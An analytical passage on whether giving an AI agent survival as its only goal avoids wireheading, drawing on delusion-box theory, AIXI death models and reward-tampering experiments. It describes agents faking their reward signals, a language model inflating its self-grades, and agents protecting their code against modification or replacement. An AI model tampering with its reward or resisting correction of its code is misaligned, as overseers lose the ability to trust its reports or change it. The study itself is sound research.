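# Self-preservation as a utility objective: does the goal of keeping one's own process running avoid wireheading and proxy failures?

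## Wireheading, proxies and two kinds of utility function

Self-preservation as a utility objective means giving an artificial agent one final goal, to keep its own process running. Agents with other goals can fail in at least two ways. They may tamper with the signal that tells them how well they are doing, which is called wireheading, or they may pursue a measurable proxy that drifts away from what people cared about. A commenter on an internet forum suggested in 2010 that an agent pursuing only its own continuation could at least avoid wireheading, because it would perceive its own running directly.

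### Utility functions, percepts and reward

In that theory, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent outputs an action, and the environment returns a *percept* (one unit of input, such as a camera frame or a line of text). The *history* is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome or history, and the agent chooses its actions to make that number as large as possible. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, the main formal treatment of survival as a goal, uses utilities from 0 to 1.

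In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a score, each percept includes a *reward*, a number that indicates success, alongside whatever else the agent observes. A person or program outside the agent supplies the reward. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent, the utility of a history is the latest reward. Ring and Orseau also define agents that need no reward, including one whose utility is 1 at the moment it reaches a fixed goal and 0 otherwise, and another that gains utility whenever it predicts its next percept correctly.

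### Wireheading

Instead of winning, Everitt and Hutter's chess program can, if it is intelligent enough, modify its sensors so that they always report the maximum reward. This is *wireheading*, which means getting high utility or reward by tampering with the signal that measures success, without achieving what the signal was meant to measure.

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments on rats with electrodes implanted in their brains. A memoir of the psychologist James Olds in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999) describes how he put one such rat in an open field and used a hand-held button to send it quarter-second bursts of current. The rat kept going back to the place where it had received the last shock. Olds and Milner published the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), after further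 tests in an operant chamber, a box in which an animal can work a lever. *Olds & Milner, 1954*, a post on the neuroscience blog NeuWrite West, reports that the rats would press a lever continually for just a brief pulse to the septal area, a region deep in the forebrain. Some of Olds's rats went on for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to a 1956 article by Olds cited in a textbook caption, Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

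Normally a rat has to find food or water to get that kind of satisfaction. The wire delivered it without either, and Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, says the rats neglected to eat in order to get it. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that the analogy with machines is exact only for agents that learn from reward, since other agents have no reward signal to trigger. This matters later because a survival goal need not involve a reward signal. For the general case, Hibbard uses Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own inputs before it receives them.

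Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, produced a version of the effect in small language models. In one task, Llama-3.1-8B wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles and graded each one from 0 to 1. In some training runs, that grade was the reward. In others, the model still graded itself, but an external score of the summary set the reward. A control condition had no self-grade. When the model's own grade was the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20.

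In their mathematical explanation, honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is below 1, while a perfect self-grade earns 1 every time. The model therefore gives up at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$ in total reward for a round of honest work, whatever happens afterwards. But a good part of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On summaries, the self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward, and by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on it.

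### Proxies

The external score in that experiment was ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference text. A poor summary can share a lot of wording, so even this score did not measure quality directly. ROUGE is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted, and optimising a proxy can raise the score without improving what it stands for.

Ring and Orseau give a small example of a proxy diverging from the designer's goal. A designer wants a robot to explore, but exploration is hard to measure, so the designer rewards the robot for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. While the robot is still clumsy, this probably works well enough, because a robot that keeps moving and hits nothing will see more of the building than one stuck against a wall. But driving in circles is an optimal way to earn the reward, because the robot never stops or hits anything, even though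 it keeps seeing the same patch of floor.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, discuss such cases under Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In the mild form, a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone gets a team that is less good than its height would suggest, because height and ability are only loosely correlated. In what they call the extremal form, strong optimisation leads to situations where the correlation no longer exists. The circling robot seems to be an example of this. Weak optimisation may not reveal the problem, since the proxy can look sound until it fails.

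A proxy can fail without any tampering. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, built an experiment in which proxy failure and tampering were separate options. An agent in a small grid world had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earned reward for finishing and for relieving three artificial "needs" that grew over time: to see new views, to grasp objects and to open doors. It could repeatedly drop the key and pick it up again, collecting relief for each pick-up. Metoyer calls this farming, and the pick-ups are real events in the grid world. In some runs the agent also had an action that reset its needs to zero, which Metoyer counts as wireheading because it alters the quantity from which the program computes the reward.

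With the reset action available, the agents learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 runs, against 71 of 80 without it. Yet tampering alone would not have given them the most reward. The relief in one episode could total at most 0.75, and Metoyer calculated, on a sample of 200 layouts, that the agent would have received more reward by finishing the task, with a reset or two along the way. The trained agents' behaviour stayed close to random. The experiment therefore shows agents failing to learn a task when an easy reward is available. Most of the theory of wireheading concerns a different case, in which a capable optimiser works out that tampering yields more reward.

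### The agent's indicator, the agent's goal and the designer's wish

"Proxy" can refer to either of two relations, and a good deal turns on keeping them apart.

An agent relies on an indicator to tell whether it has reached its goal. An agent whose goal is to win a game of chess, for example, cannot observe the win directly. It has only a sensor reading, which can be false.

The other is the relation between the agent's goal and what its designer wanted. The circling robot's instruments work, but its goal doesn't match what its designer wanted. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) explains misspecified goals in AI with the classic case of King Midas, whose wish for as much gold as possible killed the people he loved. The gold was real, but his wish left out everything else. The same paper argues that a mathematically complete utility function is impossible to write down, because no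 physical computer could work through all the possibilities it would have to cover. If that is right, a designer can bring an agent's goal closer to what they want but can never make the two match completely.

Whether wireheading is a failure by the agent's own standard depends on the agent's goal. If the goal is reward, the indicator and the goal are the same thing, so an agent that seizes the reward signal has succeeded completely. Ring and Orseau remark that such an agent, from its own perspective, "is just doing its job". The failure is entirely a mismatch between the agent's goal and what the designer wanted. If the goal is instead some fact about the world, a doctored sensor misleads the agent about what it is trying to bring about, so the agent has a reason of its own to leave the sensor alone.

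The 2010 suggestion concerns the gap between an indicator and the goal it stands for. An agent could be perfectly reliable at detecting whether it is running and at keeping itself running, yet be of no use to anyone.

### Utility from percepts and utility from a model

*Perception-based utility* is utility computed from the agent's percepts alone. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch describes the agent as sitting before a screen and trying by any means to make the bars on it as high as possible. The agent does not connect the bars with any pattern in the world behind the screen. If the bars rise whenever a man called Bob presses a button, the agent could raise them by helping Bob, threatening him, deceiving him, or getting someone else to take his place.

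*Model-based utility* is utility computed from the state of the world as the agent's model represents it. In Hibbard's description, the agent first infers a model of its environment from its interactions, then computes utility from that model. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight. He is confident that they are in the kitchen and, because he cannot hear them, that they are resting. He cares about their happiness and judges them to be reasonably happy, although he does not currently perceive them.

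The contrast that Everitt and Hutter draw comes down to two formulas for the value of an action $a$, the one on the left for an agent that maximises reward and the one on the right for an agent with a utility function $u$ over states of the world:

$$V_{\text{reward}}(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\sum_{r}r\,P(r\mid s) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{utility}}(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\,u(s)$$

Here $P(s\mid a)$ is the agent's estimate of the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $P(r\mid s)$ is its estimate of the probability that it will then observe reward $r$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chess program wins 60% of the time when it plays honestly and loses otherwise. Honest play is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 under either formula. Rewiring the sensor forfeits the game but makes the sensor report 1. The left formula values that action at 1, so the program rewires the sensor, while the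 right formula values it at −1, so the program plays chess. The program has the same beliefs in both calculations, including the belief that the rewired sensor's report would be false.

Some utility functions are harder to classify. Heinisch proposed replacing the reward with a function of the whole history of actions and percepts. *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions* objected that this function still depends only on what the agent observes. It could penalise actions that look like tampering, but the agent would exploit any flaw in the penalty. The response suggested applying the utility function to the program that the world runs on, together with the agent's actions. This version is model-based, since the agent has to work out which program that might be.

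The designer of a model-based utility function must specify in advance which features of the world count, in terms that will match a model the agent has not yet learned. Everitt and Hutter note that this is hard for a vague goal such as making humans happy, and harder still when the agent's internal representation is opaque to its designers, as in a neural network. The agent also builds its model from percepts, so it can still be wrong about those features. Hibbard maintains that such agents can avoid wireheading, but other writers dispute this.

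### The universal agent

Most of the formal arguments about wireheading and survival concern a *universal agent*, an idealised, incomputable agent that weighs every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. AIXI in effect starts with a list of all the computer programs that could be producing its percepts and removes any whose output disagrees with what it has observed. Each remaining program $q$ has weight $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. For each possible action, AIXI takes a weighted average over the remaining programs to see what might follow, assuming it will also choose as well as possible at every later step.

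Ring and Orseau's version of the rule, with their separate equations put together, is

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in A}\sum_{o\in O}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao),\quad\text{where}\quad v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_{a\in A}\sum_{o\in O}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $h$ is the history so far and $|h|$ its length; $ha$ is that history with action $a$ added, and $hao$ the same with percept $o$ added as well.
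- $A$ is the set of possible actions and $O$ the set of possible percepts; $a^{*}$ is the action the agent takes.
- $\rho(o\mid ha)$ is the probability the agent gives to receiving percept $o$ after taking action $a$, which it gets from the weighted programs.
- $u(h)$ is the utility of a history.
- $w(t,|h|)$ is the weight that the agent, deciding at time $t$, puts on utility at the step where the history has length $|h|$. For the reinforcement-learning agent it is 1 up to a fixed number of steps ahead and 0 beyond.
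- $v_t(h)$ is the value of a history: its own weighted utility plus the expected value of the best continuation.

The right-hand part is recursive. To calculate the value of a history, the agent must calculate the value of every history that could extend it, and so on for as long as the weights are nonzero.

No computer could carry out this rule, but Ring and Orseau use it because only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, which makes them useful for studying the limits of computable ones. The rule also separates the agent's goal from its reasoning, so changing $u(h)$ changes only what the agent pursues. If $u(h)$ is the latest reward, for example, the agent pursues reward.

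Survival is harder to express as a goal for an agent like AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game from outside. Nothing that happens in the game can change or delete the player, so the player's survival is never at risk. To define an agent whose goal was to survive, Ring and Orseau first had to move the agent's code into the environment, where other things could overwrite it.

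## The case for survival as a goal that needs no proxy

### The 2010 proposal

In June 2010, a remark about Descartes prompted a forum commenter to suggest that the simplest possible utility function would value only the survival of the agent's own mind, in the spirit of "I think, therefore I am". To the commenter, this function also seemed immune to wireheading, because the agent would be optimising something "directly perceivable" and would not need a proxy.

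Descartes looked for a belief that no deception could overturn. He imagined a powerful deceiver who falsified everything he perceived, and concluded that even this deceiver could not make him wrong about his own existence, since he had to exist to be deceived. An agent that tampers with its own inputs is in much the same position, except that it deceives itself. If its existence holds under every deception, an agent that cares only about existing would seem to gain nothing by falsifying its inputs.

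When someone objected that "me" was as obscure as consciousness, the commenter answered that they meant "mind" in a sense an outsider could observe and test, namely a program that chooses actions that let it keep running. They thought writing such a program might be a trickier version of writing a quine, a program that prints its own source code. They also admitted they could not see how to express "me" in code, and much of the thread was about that difficulty.

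### The argument in steps

The commenter stated the claim of immunity in one sentence. Written out in full, with an unstated assumption added at the start, it goes like this:

1. Wireheading requires an indicator that can come apart from what it indicates.
2. An agent perceives its own running directly, without any indicator.
3. The agent's only goal is to keep running.
4. So the agent has no indicator to tamper with, and it cannot wirehead.

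The assumption about indicators is unreliable, because an agent can perceive its goal directly and still wirehead, as the agent that wants only reward does. If anything, direct perception makes tampering easier, because an agent that controls its percepts controls everything it wants.

A survival goal therefore needs some other protection. A fact that must be true whenever the agent receives a percept, whatever the percept shows, would help. The fact that the agent is running is a better candidate than the fact that it has won at chess. Even a false reading of "all is well" has to reach something that is running, whereas a reward of 1 can arrive without a win. The argument becomes much stronger if its second premise is that any percept has to reach something that is running, rather than that the agent perceives its running directly.

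### A formal version

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a definition of death that fits this version closely. AIXI's list of possible worlds includes programs that stop producing output at some point, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die at the next step:

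$$L(ha)=1-\sum_{o\in O}\rho(o\mid ha)$$

The symbols have the same meanings as in the decision rule above. Death here means that no further percept arrives. If the agent gives probability 0.6 to one percept and 0.3 to another, and no others are possible, its estimated probability of death is the remaining 0.1. The agent chooses each action in response to a history that ends in a percept, so without a new percept it also stops acting. For Demski and Garrabrant's video-game player, this would mean that the screen goes blank and the game ends, although the player is unharmed.

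On this definition any percept proves that the agent has not died so far. Suppose, then, that the agent gets a utility of 1 for every percept it receives, regardless of content. Martin and colleagues do not discuss this particular goal, but their formula for the value of a plan reduces in this case, apart from a constant factor, to

$$V=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k\,S_k$$

where $S_k$ is the probability that the agent will still be receiving percepts at step $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight it puts on that step. The content of the percepts has dropped out. If the agent doctors what it sees, the sum stays the same unless the doctoring changes its chances of survival, so it has no motive to doctor anything. This is the proposal at its best. It also gives some support to the commenter's claim about simplicity, since a utility function that always returns 1 is about as simple as a function can be.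 But it is so simple only because the formalism has already separated the agent from its environment and supplied a count of its percepts. For a real machine, the designer would first have to say what counts as the agent and what counts as running.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding the same amount to every reward does not change which plan is best. Martin and colleagues prove that this fails once death is possible, because death contributes zero reward. If rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment will avoid any action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as another action has some positive value. If all rewards are negative, it will seek death. For example, an agent that received −1 for every percept would end itself at the first opportunity.

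The formula also has a loophole because its sum counts steps, and a step need not last any fixed time. A physical agent might raise its expected total by splitting its input into smaller and more frequent percepts, without surviving any longer. This looks like another form of wireheading, through the agent's clock. A designer could perhaps fix the length of a step, but the agent would then need a reliable clock, which is itself an indicator.

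The result also depends on the weak definition of "survival" used here. Ring and Orseau's survival agent has a stricter goal, which is to keep its original code unchanged, and receiving a percept does not prove that the code is intact.

### The reply that perceptions are only signals

Another commenter in the 2010 thread asked why anyone should think that an agent can directly perceive its own mind, or anything else. The commenter wrote that a perception is just a signal inside the agent, such as a voltage or a train of neural firings, and is never identical to the thing that caused it. People can easily be mistaken about who they are.

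This is close to the philosophical position of indirect realism. *Indirect realism illustrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as the idea that everything we experience exists as a representation inside the brain. In a deliberately simplified picture, the post compares the brain to a little projector that creates a replica from the signals it gets from the eyes and ears.

The reply refutes the premise as the first commenter stated it. A program that checks whether it is running has to read some signal, such as its entry in the operating system's list of processes or a "heartbeat" message that it sends every second to show that it is still working. The entry can be out of date, and a small separate script can keep sending heartbeats after the main program has crashed. An agent whose goal was to keep that reading positive could tamper with the reading, much as the chess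 program tampered with its sensor.

The revised premise still holds because it does not depend on what the signal shows. Even a voltage that misrepresents the world occurs in a working circuit, just as a person who is completely mistaken about who they are must still exist. But the agent can infer only that something is running, not that it is the program its designer started or that the hardware will last until tomorrow.

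Also, only the process itself can have this certainty. The first commenter wanted a goal that an outsider could test, but an outsider has to rely on an indicator, such as the process list. If the designer defines the goal by that test, the indicator can again differ from the intended goal.

### Predicting survival

Whenever an agent can check whether it is running, the answer is yes, so the check cannot help it choose between two actions. To choose, the agent needs the probabilities $S_k$ for future steps, which it must estimate from the content of its percepts, and that content can be false.

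Hibbard uses an example to show that an agent with an inaccurate model can fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. If a pistol is lying on the table and he models it as a hair dryer, he may shoot himself in the head trying to dry his hair. The example is especially relevant to a survival goal, because being completely certain of his own existence up to the moment of the shot would not help him.

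A survival agent has a reason to keep its instruments accurate. Suppose a battery-powered robot's only goal is to keep running. If it fixed its battery gauge at "full", every percept would still be proof that it was running, until the battery died. A capable robot would foresee this and leave the gauge alone. This is an advantage over an agent whose goal is for the gauge to read "full", but it is not specific to survival. The chess program that computed its utility from states of the world had the same kind of reason to leave its sensor alone, though its only goal was to win.

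A long record of survival can make AIXI's predictions about its survival worse. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI becomes increasingly confident that it is in a safe environment, and that its estimated probability of dying on the course of action it actually follows tends to zero, whatever the true probability is.

Suppose an agent initially considers two worlds equally likely: a safe one in which it never dies, and a dangerous one in which every step carries a 1% risk of death. Each percept it receives makes the safe world slightly more probable, because the agent was certain to survive the step in that world but had only a 99% chance in the other. After 500 steps, the probability it gives to the dangerous world has fallen from 50% to about 0.65%. Its estimate of the risk at the next step has fallen from 0.5% to less than 0.01%, although the actual risk is still 1% if it is in the dangerous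 world.

The agent reasonably treats its survival as good evidence that it is in the safe world, because it would have had less than a 1% chance of lasting so long in the dangerous one. But an agent can only learn from histories in which it survived, so the fact it can be surest of, that it has kept running up to now, is a poor guide to how long it will keep running.

AIXI's confidence that it will survive need not extend to actions it does not take. Martin and colleagues give an example in which it keeps assigning a high probability of death to actions it has avoided. They write that AIXI "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". Such an agent would be complacent about its usual behavior but might still be cautious about changing it.

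### The argument from selection

Evolution also seems to support the idea that persistence corrects false signals. Tomasik (2014) calls wireheading evolutionarily maladaptive because an organism that can trigger its own reward signals concentrates on doing so and stops acting effectively in the world. Drug addicts who care more about the next hit than about food or sex, for example, are less likely to pass on their genes. He expects evolution to favour individuals who do not find a drug very rewarding if the drug is common enough in their species' surroundings.

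He treats boredom in a similar way. Without boredom or diminishing returns, an animal that learns from reward might go on exploiting a single source until it died of exhaustion or dehydration. When Tomasik asked the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2014 whether AIs were likely to wirehead, Schmidhuber applied the same reasoning and pointed out that the ones that did not would be the ones to survive. *Survival is the Only Reward* (Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim about a self-training language model, though the system actually measured freed storage space.

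This argument is attractive because selection depends on what actually happens to an organism, not on what its own signals register. An animal that feels well fed but eats nothing will starve, and no change to its brain can prevent that.

But selection acts on organisms from outside, and it need not make survival one of their goals. Tomasik himself says that humans are "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers". They pursue concrete things, such as their own happiness and that of other people, which are proxies for evolutionary fitness. The neural circuit that makes sugar taste good also responds to a convincing artificial sweetener. Tomasik sketches a utility function for a social animal that gives its own happiness a weight of 1, the happiness of each child or brother 0.5, a spouse's 0.3 and a best friend's 0.1, but includes no term for the animal's survival. Evolution selects for a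 kind of persistence, yet it has produced creatures that pursue proxies, and these proxies fail when circumstances change. Tomasik passes on examples from a friend, including junk food and sex with birth control.

Selection also favours a different kind of persistence from the one in the 2010 proposal, which concerns a single process that keeps itself going. Genes spread through relatives, so a parent who dies saving several children may do better in evolutionary terms than one who stays alive. Selection could correct a single process only by ending it, and the process could learn nothing from that. The argument from selection gives some reason to expect less wireheading among systems that have competed for a long time, but Tomasik is unsure how much of this would be due to selection, since he suspects that many newly created agents would not wirehead anyway.

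### The argument from autopoiesis

A different argument starts from what it takes to be an agent. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used the word *autopoiesis*, meaning self-production, for how a living system continually makes the parts that keep it going. For example, a cell's chemistry builds the membrane that holds that chemistry in. A bacterium has no nervous system, yet it keeps its internal ion concentrations within limits and corrects them when its surroundings change. Those limits follow from what the bacterium needs to go on producing itself, so nobody outside has to set them.

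Applied to machines, the argument is that an agent can cope with a changing or hostile world only if it maintains a self distinct from that world. Thinking uses time and energy, but thinking too little at a critical moment can do more harm. Something therefore has to bear both consequences and weigh them against each other, and agents that do this badly do not last. If this is right, a robust agent already works to preserve itself, whatever else its designer asks of it. Survival would be a natural goal for such an agent, and its designer would not need to invent a proxy for it.

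The argument is more plausible for systems that have to keep themselves running. A chess program can play superbly without doing so, because people supply its electricity and the rules of chess never change. An autonomous machine that had to find its own power and fend off rivals would be more like the bacterium.

Even for that machine, the conclusion about goals does not follow. A climber has to keep warm in order to reach the summit. Keeping warm is an *instrumental goal*, wanted because it serves another goal, while reaching the summit is a *terminal goal*, wanted for itself. The argument from autopoiesis supports self-maintenance as an instrumental goal, but the 2010 proposal makes it the only terminal goal.

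It is also not obvious which self the agent would maintain. A caterpillar becomes a butterfly, and a body protects itself partly by killing its own cells when they turn cancerous. In both cases the system continues while much of what made it up disappears. A program that maintained itself in this sense might replace most of its own code.

Self-maintenance does not rule out wireheading either. Organisms regulate themselves through receptors, which respond to fake stimuli as well as real ones. The rats with electrodes in their brains were clearly self-producing systems, yet they neglected to eat in order to get more current. A rat that stops eating has stopped maintaining itself and will not be an agent for much longer, as a defender could point out. But this repeats the argument from selection, which helps predict which agents will survive but does not establish what any of them is trying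 to achieve.

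## Survival agents and the delusion box

An agent's goal is hard to infer from its behaviour, but a formal model specifies the goal, so one can work out which behaviour serves it best. Ring and Orseau did this for five kinds of universal agent, one of which cares only about survival. They first gave the agents a device for falsifying their own inputs, and then let the world rewrite the agents' code. They present their conclusions as seven numbered "statements", each backed by an "argument", because most of them are not theorems with proofs.

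### How the box works

Ring and Orseau divide everything outside the agent into two parts. The *inner environment* is the world proper. The *delusion box* sits between that world and the agent, where it converts each observation from the inner environment into the one that the agent receives. The agent itself writes the program that does the converting, so its action at each step $t$ has two components:

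$$a_t=\langle d_t,\;a^{e}_t\rangle \qquad\qquad o_t=d_t(o^{e}_t)$$

- $d_t$ is the program that the agent sends to the box, a function from observations to observations.
- $a^{e}_t$ is the agent's ordinary action in the inner environment.
- $o^{e}_t$ is the observation that the inner environment produces, and $o_t$ is the one that reaches the agent.

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. If a chess-playing agent sent it a program that ignored its input and always returned a picture of a won position, the agent would see a win regardless of the actual position. The inner environment has no access to the program, so nothing in the world reacts to it. The box represents any similar shortcut a real agent might find, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

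An agent does not know in advance that its actions have these two components, and only some of the worlds it considers possible contain a box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to give the box's existence whatever probability their arguments require.

### The threshold for an agent that seeks reward

Since the reward is part of the observation, an agent with a box can program it to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau work out when the agent will do this by comparing the value of using the box with the value of not using it. Let $p$ be the agent's probability that a box exists, and $r$ the reward per step it expects without using one.

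If the agent tries to use the box and the box exists, it gets 1. If there is no box, the attempt might earn nothing, so the attempt is worth at least $p$. If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets $r$ in a world with a box. In a world without one it might do better, but it can never get more than 1. Honest behaviour is therefore worth at most $pr+(1-p)$. The agent will certainly use the box once

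$$p>pr+(1-p),\quad\text{that is, once}\quad p>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.5 will try to use the box once it is more than 2/3 sure that the box exists. At $p=0.7$, the attempt is worth at least 0.7, while acting honestly is worth at most $0.35+0.3=0.65$. If the agent expects no honest reward, the threshold is 1/2. With an honest reward of 0.9, it is $1/1.1$, or about 0.91. The threshold approaches 1 as the honest reward $r$ does, because an agent that receives nearly full reward has almost nothing to gain from the box.

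These thresholds are upper limits, because the calculation assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box, which favours honesty. Ring and Orseau do not work out the case in which the agent expects the same honest reward $r$ in both kinds of world. In that case, the agent would switch once $p$ exceeds $r$, which is 0.5 in the first example and 0.9 in the second.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, according to the LessWrong wiki entry *Delusion Box*. Ring and Orseau add that the Gödel machine would not be safe either. This is Schmidhuber's design for a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Requiring a proof protects against mistakes, but it would not stop an agent whose goal is reward from using the delusion box, because doing so serves that goal.

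### Goals, predictions and knowledge

The goal-seeking agent judges success from its observations alone, and each step of delay halves the value of success to it. Suppose the shortest series of observations that would count as success takes 3 steps to fake, while actually reaching the goal takes 10. Faking success is then worth at least $p\times 2^{-3}$, and reaching the goal honestly is worth $2^{-10}$, so the agent will use the box once $p$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1%.

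The prediction-seeking agent keeps making prediction errors in the complicated real world, but it can program the delusion box to show it something perfectly predictable. It will do so as soon as it calculates that a box probably exists.

Both of these agents have to replace what they see of the world, while the reward-seeking agent has to change only one number and can keep watching everything else. Ring and Orseau therefore think the first two are closer to human drug users, who lose touch with their surroundings. This difference matters once the agents can die, because an agent that still sees the world can still look out for threats.

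The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Its utility is $u(h)=-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior probability of the worlds that fit its history. Unexpected observations rule out more worlds than expected ones, so the agent seeks them. The delusion box cannot provide them because the agent wrote the box's program and can foresee its output. At best, using the box confirms that the world contains one, and the agent must still observe the world without the box to learn what else it contains. Ring and Orseau conclude that the fully informed version of this agent will not use the box consistently, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

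In an interview by Luke Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained the difference by saying that an agent can easily fake rewards but not knowledge. The agent already knows anything it might plant in its surroundings.

### Mortality and the survival agent

So far the agents have been immortal and had nothing to lose by using the box. A companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), took a first step towards mortality. The environment could read the agent's code but not change it, and the agent could modify itself, so it could turn itself into something that no longer pursued its goal. The test case was the Simpleton Gambit. LessWrong's page *Simpleton Gambit* describes this as an offer of extremely high reward to an agent that will make itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default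 action. An agent that simply maximises utility accepts if the offer is genuine. An agent that valued only keeping its own code unchanged would have no reason to accept, because it would place no value on reward.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* the environment can write the code as well as read it, and an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code it finds stored there. The agent's action gains a third component, the code that it proposes for its own next step. Each percept now has two parts:

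$$o_t=\langle o''_t,\;c_t\rangle$$

Here $o''_t$ is the observation that comes out of the delusion box, and $c_t$ is the agent's code after any changes the environment has made to it. The code does not pass through the box, and the external computer runs it next.

Everitt et al. (2016) concluded in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless exactly when an agent plans by predicting what its future code would do, whatever that code might be, and scoring the results with its current utility function. An agent that foresaw its replacement by a worse program would count that as a loss and try to prevent it. This gives every agent in the model some reason to protect its code, even if its goal is not survival.

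For the survival agent, protecting the code is the whole goal. Ring and Orseau define its utility by comparing the current code with the original code $c_0$:

$$u_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c_t=c_0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent looks a fixed number of steps ahead, so it prefers the plan with the highest expected number of steps in which its code matches the original. Unlike in Martin and colleagues' definition, changing a single character of the code counts as death here, even if the agent still runs just as well.

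### Whether the survival agent avoids the box

Ring and Orseau write that it "seems intuitively clear" that the survival agent will avoid the box's interference, because the agent values information about threats to its code and the box provides none. If a program is about to overwrite the agent, reassuring but false observations will not stop it and may hide the warning signs. Ring and Orseau offer no proof of this claim, and it is not among their seven statements.

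They also note that, as an exception, the best survival agent would use the box if the environment might otherwise modify the agent. Such an environment would presumably have to detect whether the agent was using the box, which the original set-up seems to exclude because the program is unreadable.

The informal argument may also prove slightly less than Ring and Orseau suggest. It gives the agent a reason to avoid losing useful information, but an agent could use the box without losing any, for example by altering a corner of its camera image that never shows anything dangerous. Its chances of survival would be the same, so its decision rule would rank the two options equally, and Ring and Orseau break ties by a fixed ordering of the actions. An agent that already knew everything about a deterministic world would need no observations at all, and could replace them with anything. The safer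 conclusion is that a survival agent gains nothing from delusion as such. This is nearly enough for the 2010 proposal, since the commenter claimed only that the agent would have no motive to wirehead.

### When a survival agent stops exploring

A survival agent benefits from understanding its surroundings, because it can then plan to avoid danger. But exploring can itself be dangerous. Ring and Orseau's fifth statement is that in some environments the agent will stop exploring, and they construct an environment to show how. The agent has two actions in the inner environment, 0 and 1. If it chooses 1, nothing happens to it. If it chooses 0, the environment deletes its program for one step and restores it on the next:

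$$o_t=\begin{cases}\langle 0,\,0\rangle & \text{if } a^{e}_t=0 \text{ and } c_{t-1}=c_0\\ \langle 0,\,c_0\rangle & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first entry in each pair is an uninformative observation, and the second is the agent's code, where 0 means the code has been deleted. The deletion works as a punishment, because the agent loses exactly one step of utility. After enough experience, the agent becomes so confident that action 0 leads to this punishment that it never takes that action again.

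Some invented numbers show why the agent gets stuck. Suppose it assigns 90% probability to a world in which action 0 is punished by the loss of one step, and 10% to a world in which action 0 is harmless and reveals a hiding place that would save it an average of 5 steps later. The expected loss from trying action 0 is 0.9 steps and the expected gain is 0.5, so the agent does not try it. It therefore learns nothing new about action 0, and its next calculation gives the same result.

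The environment might change after the agent's last attempt. For example, action 0 might become harmless, or even the only way to escape a new danger, and the agent would not find out. Ring and Orseau point out that it may therefore miss information that matters to its goal.

Other goals can cause this problem too. The argument borrows a technique that Orseau had used to show that AIXI, which seeks reward, stops exploring in some environments. But a survival agent has one less incentive to explore. A reward-seeking agent that receives 0.5 per step may find an action that gives it 0.8. A survival agent already has the maximum utility of 1 on every step that its code is intact, so exploring can benefit it only by preventing a later loss. The complacent but cautious AIXI that Martin and colleagues described is in a similar position.

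### How a reward-seeking agent comes to pursue survival

In the sixth statement, Ring and Orseau argue that, under two special conditions, a fully informed reward-seeking agent that has a delusion box and can die is equivalent to the fully informed survival agent.

One condition is that the environment can turn the agent's code into only one other program, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action. The simpleton sets the box to output 0, including a reward of 0, and never restores the original agent. The other condition is that the agent can falsify its reward and still receive everything the inner environment reports, including the true reward.

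The argument then has two halves. As long as the agent's code is intact, it sets the box to show a reward of 1, because anything less would not be optimal. If the simpleton has replaced it, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is running:

$$r_t=1 \iff c_{t-1}=c_0$$

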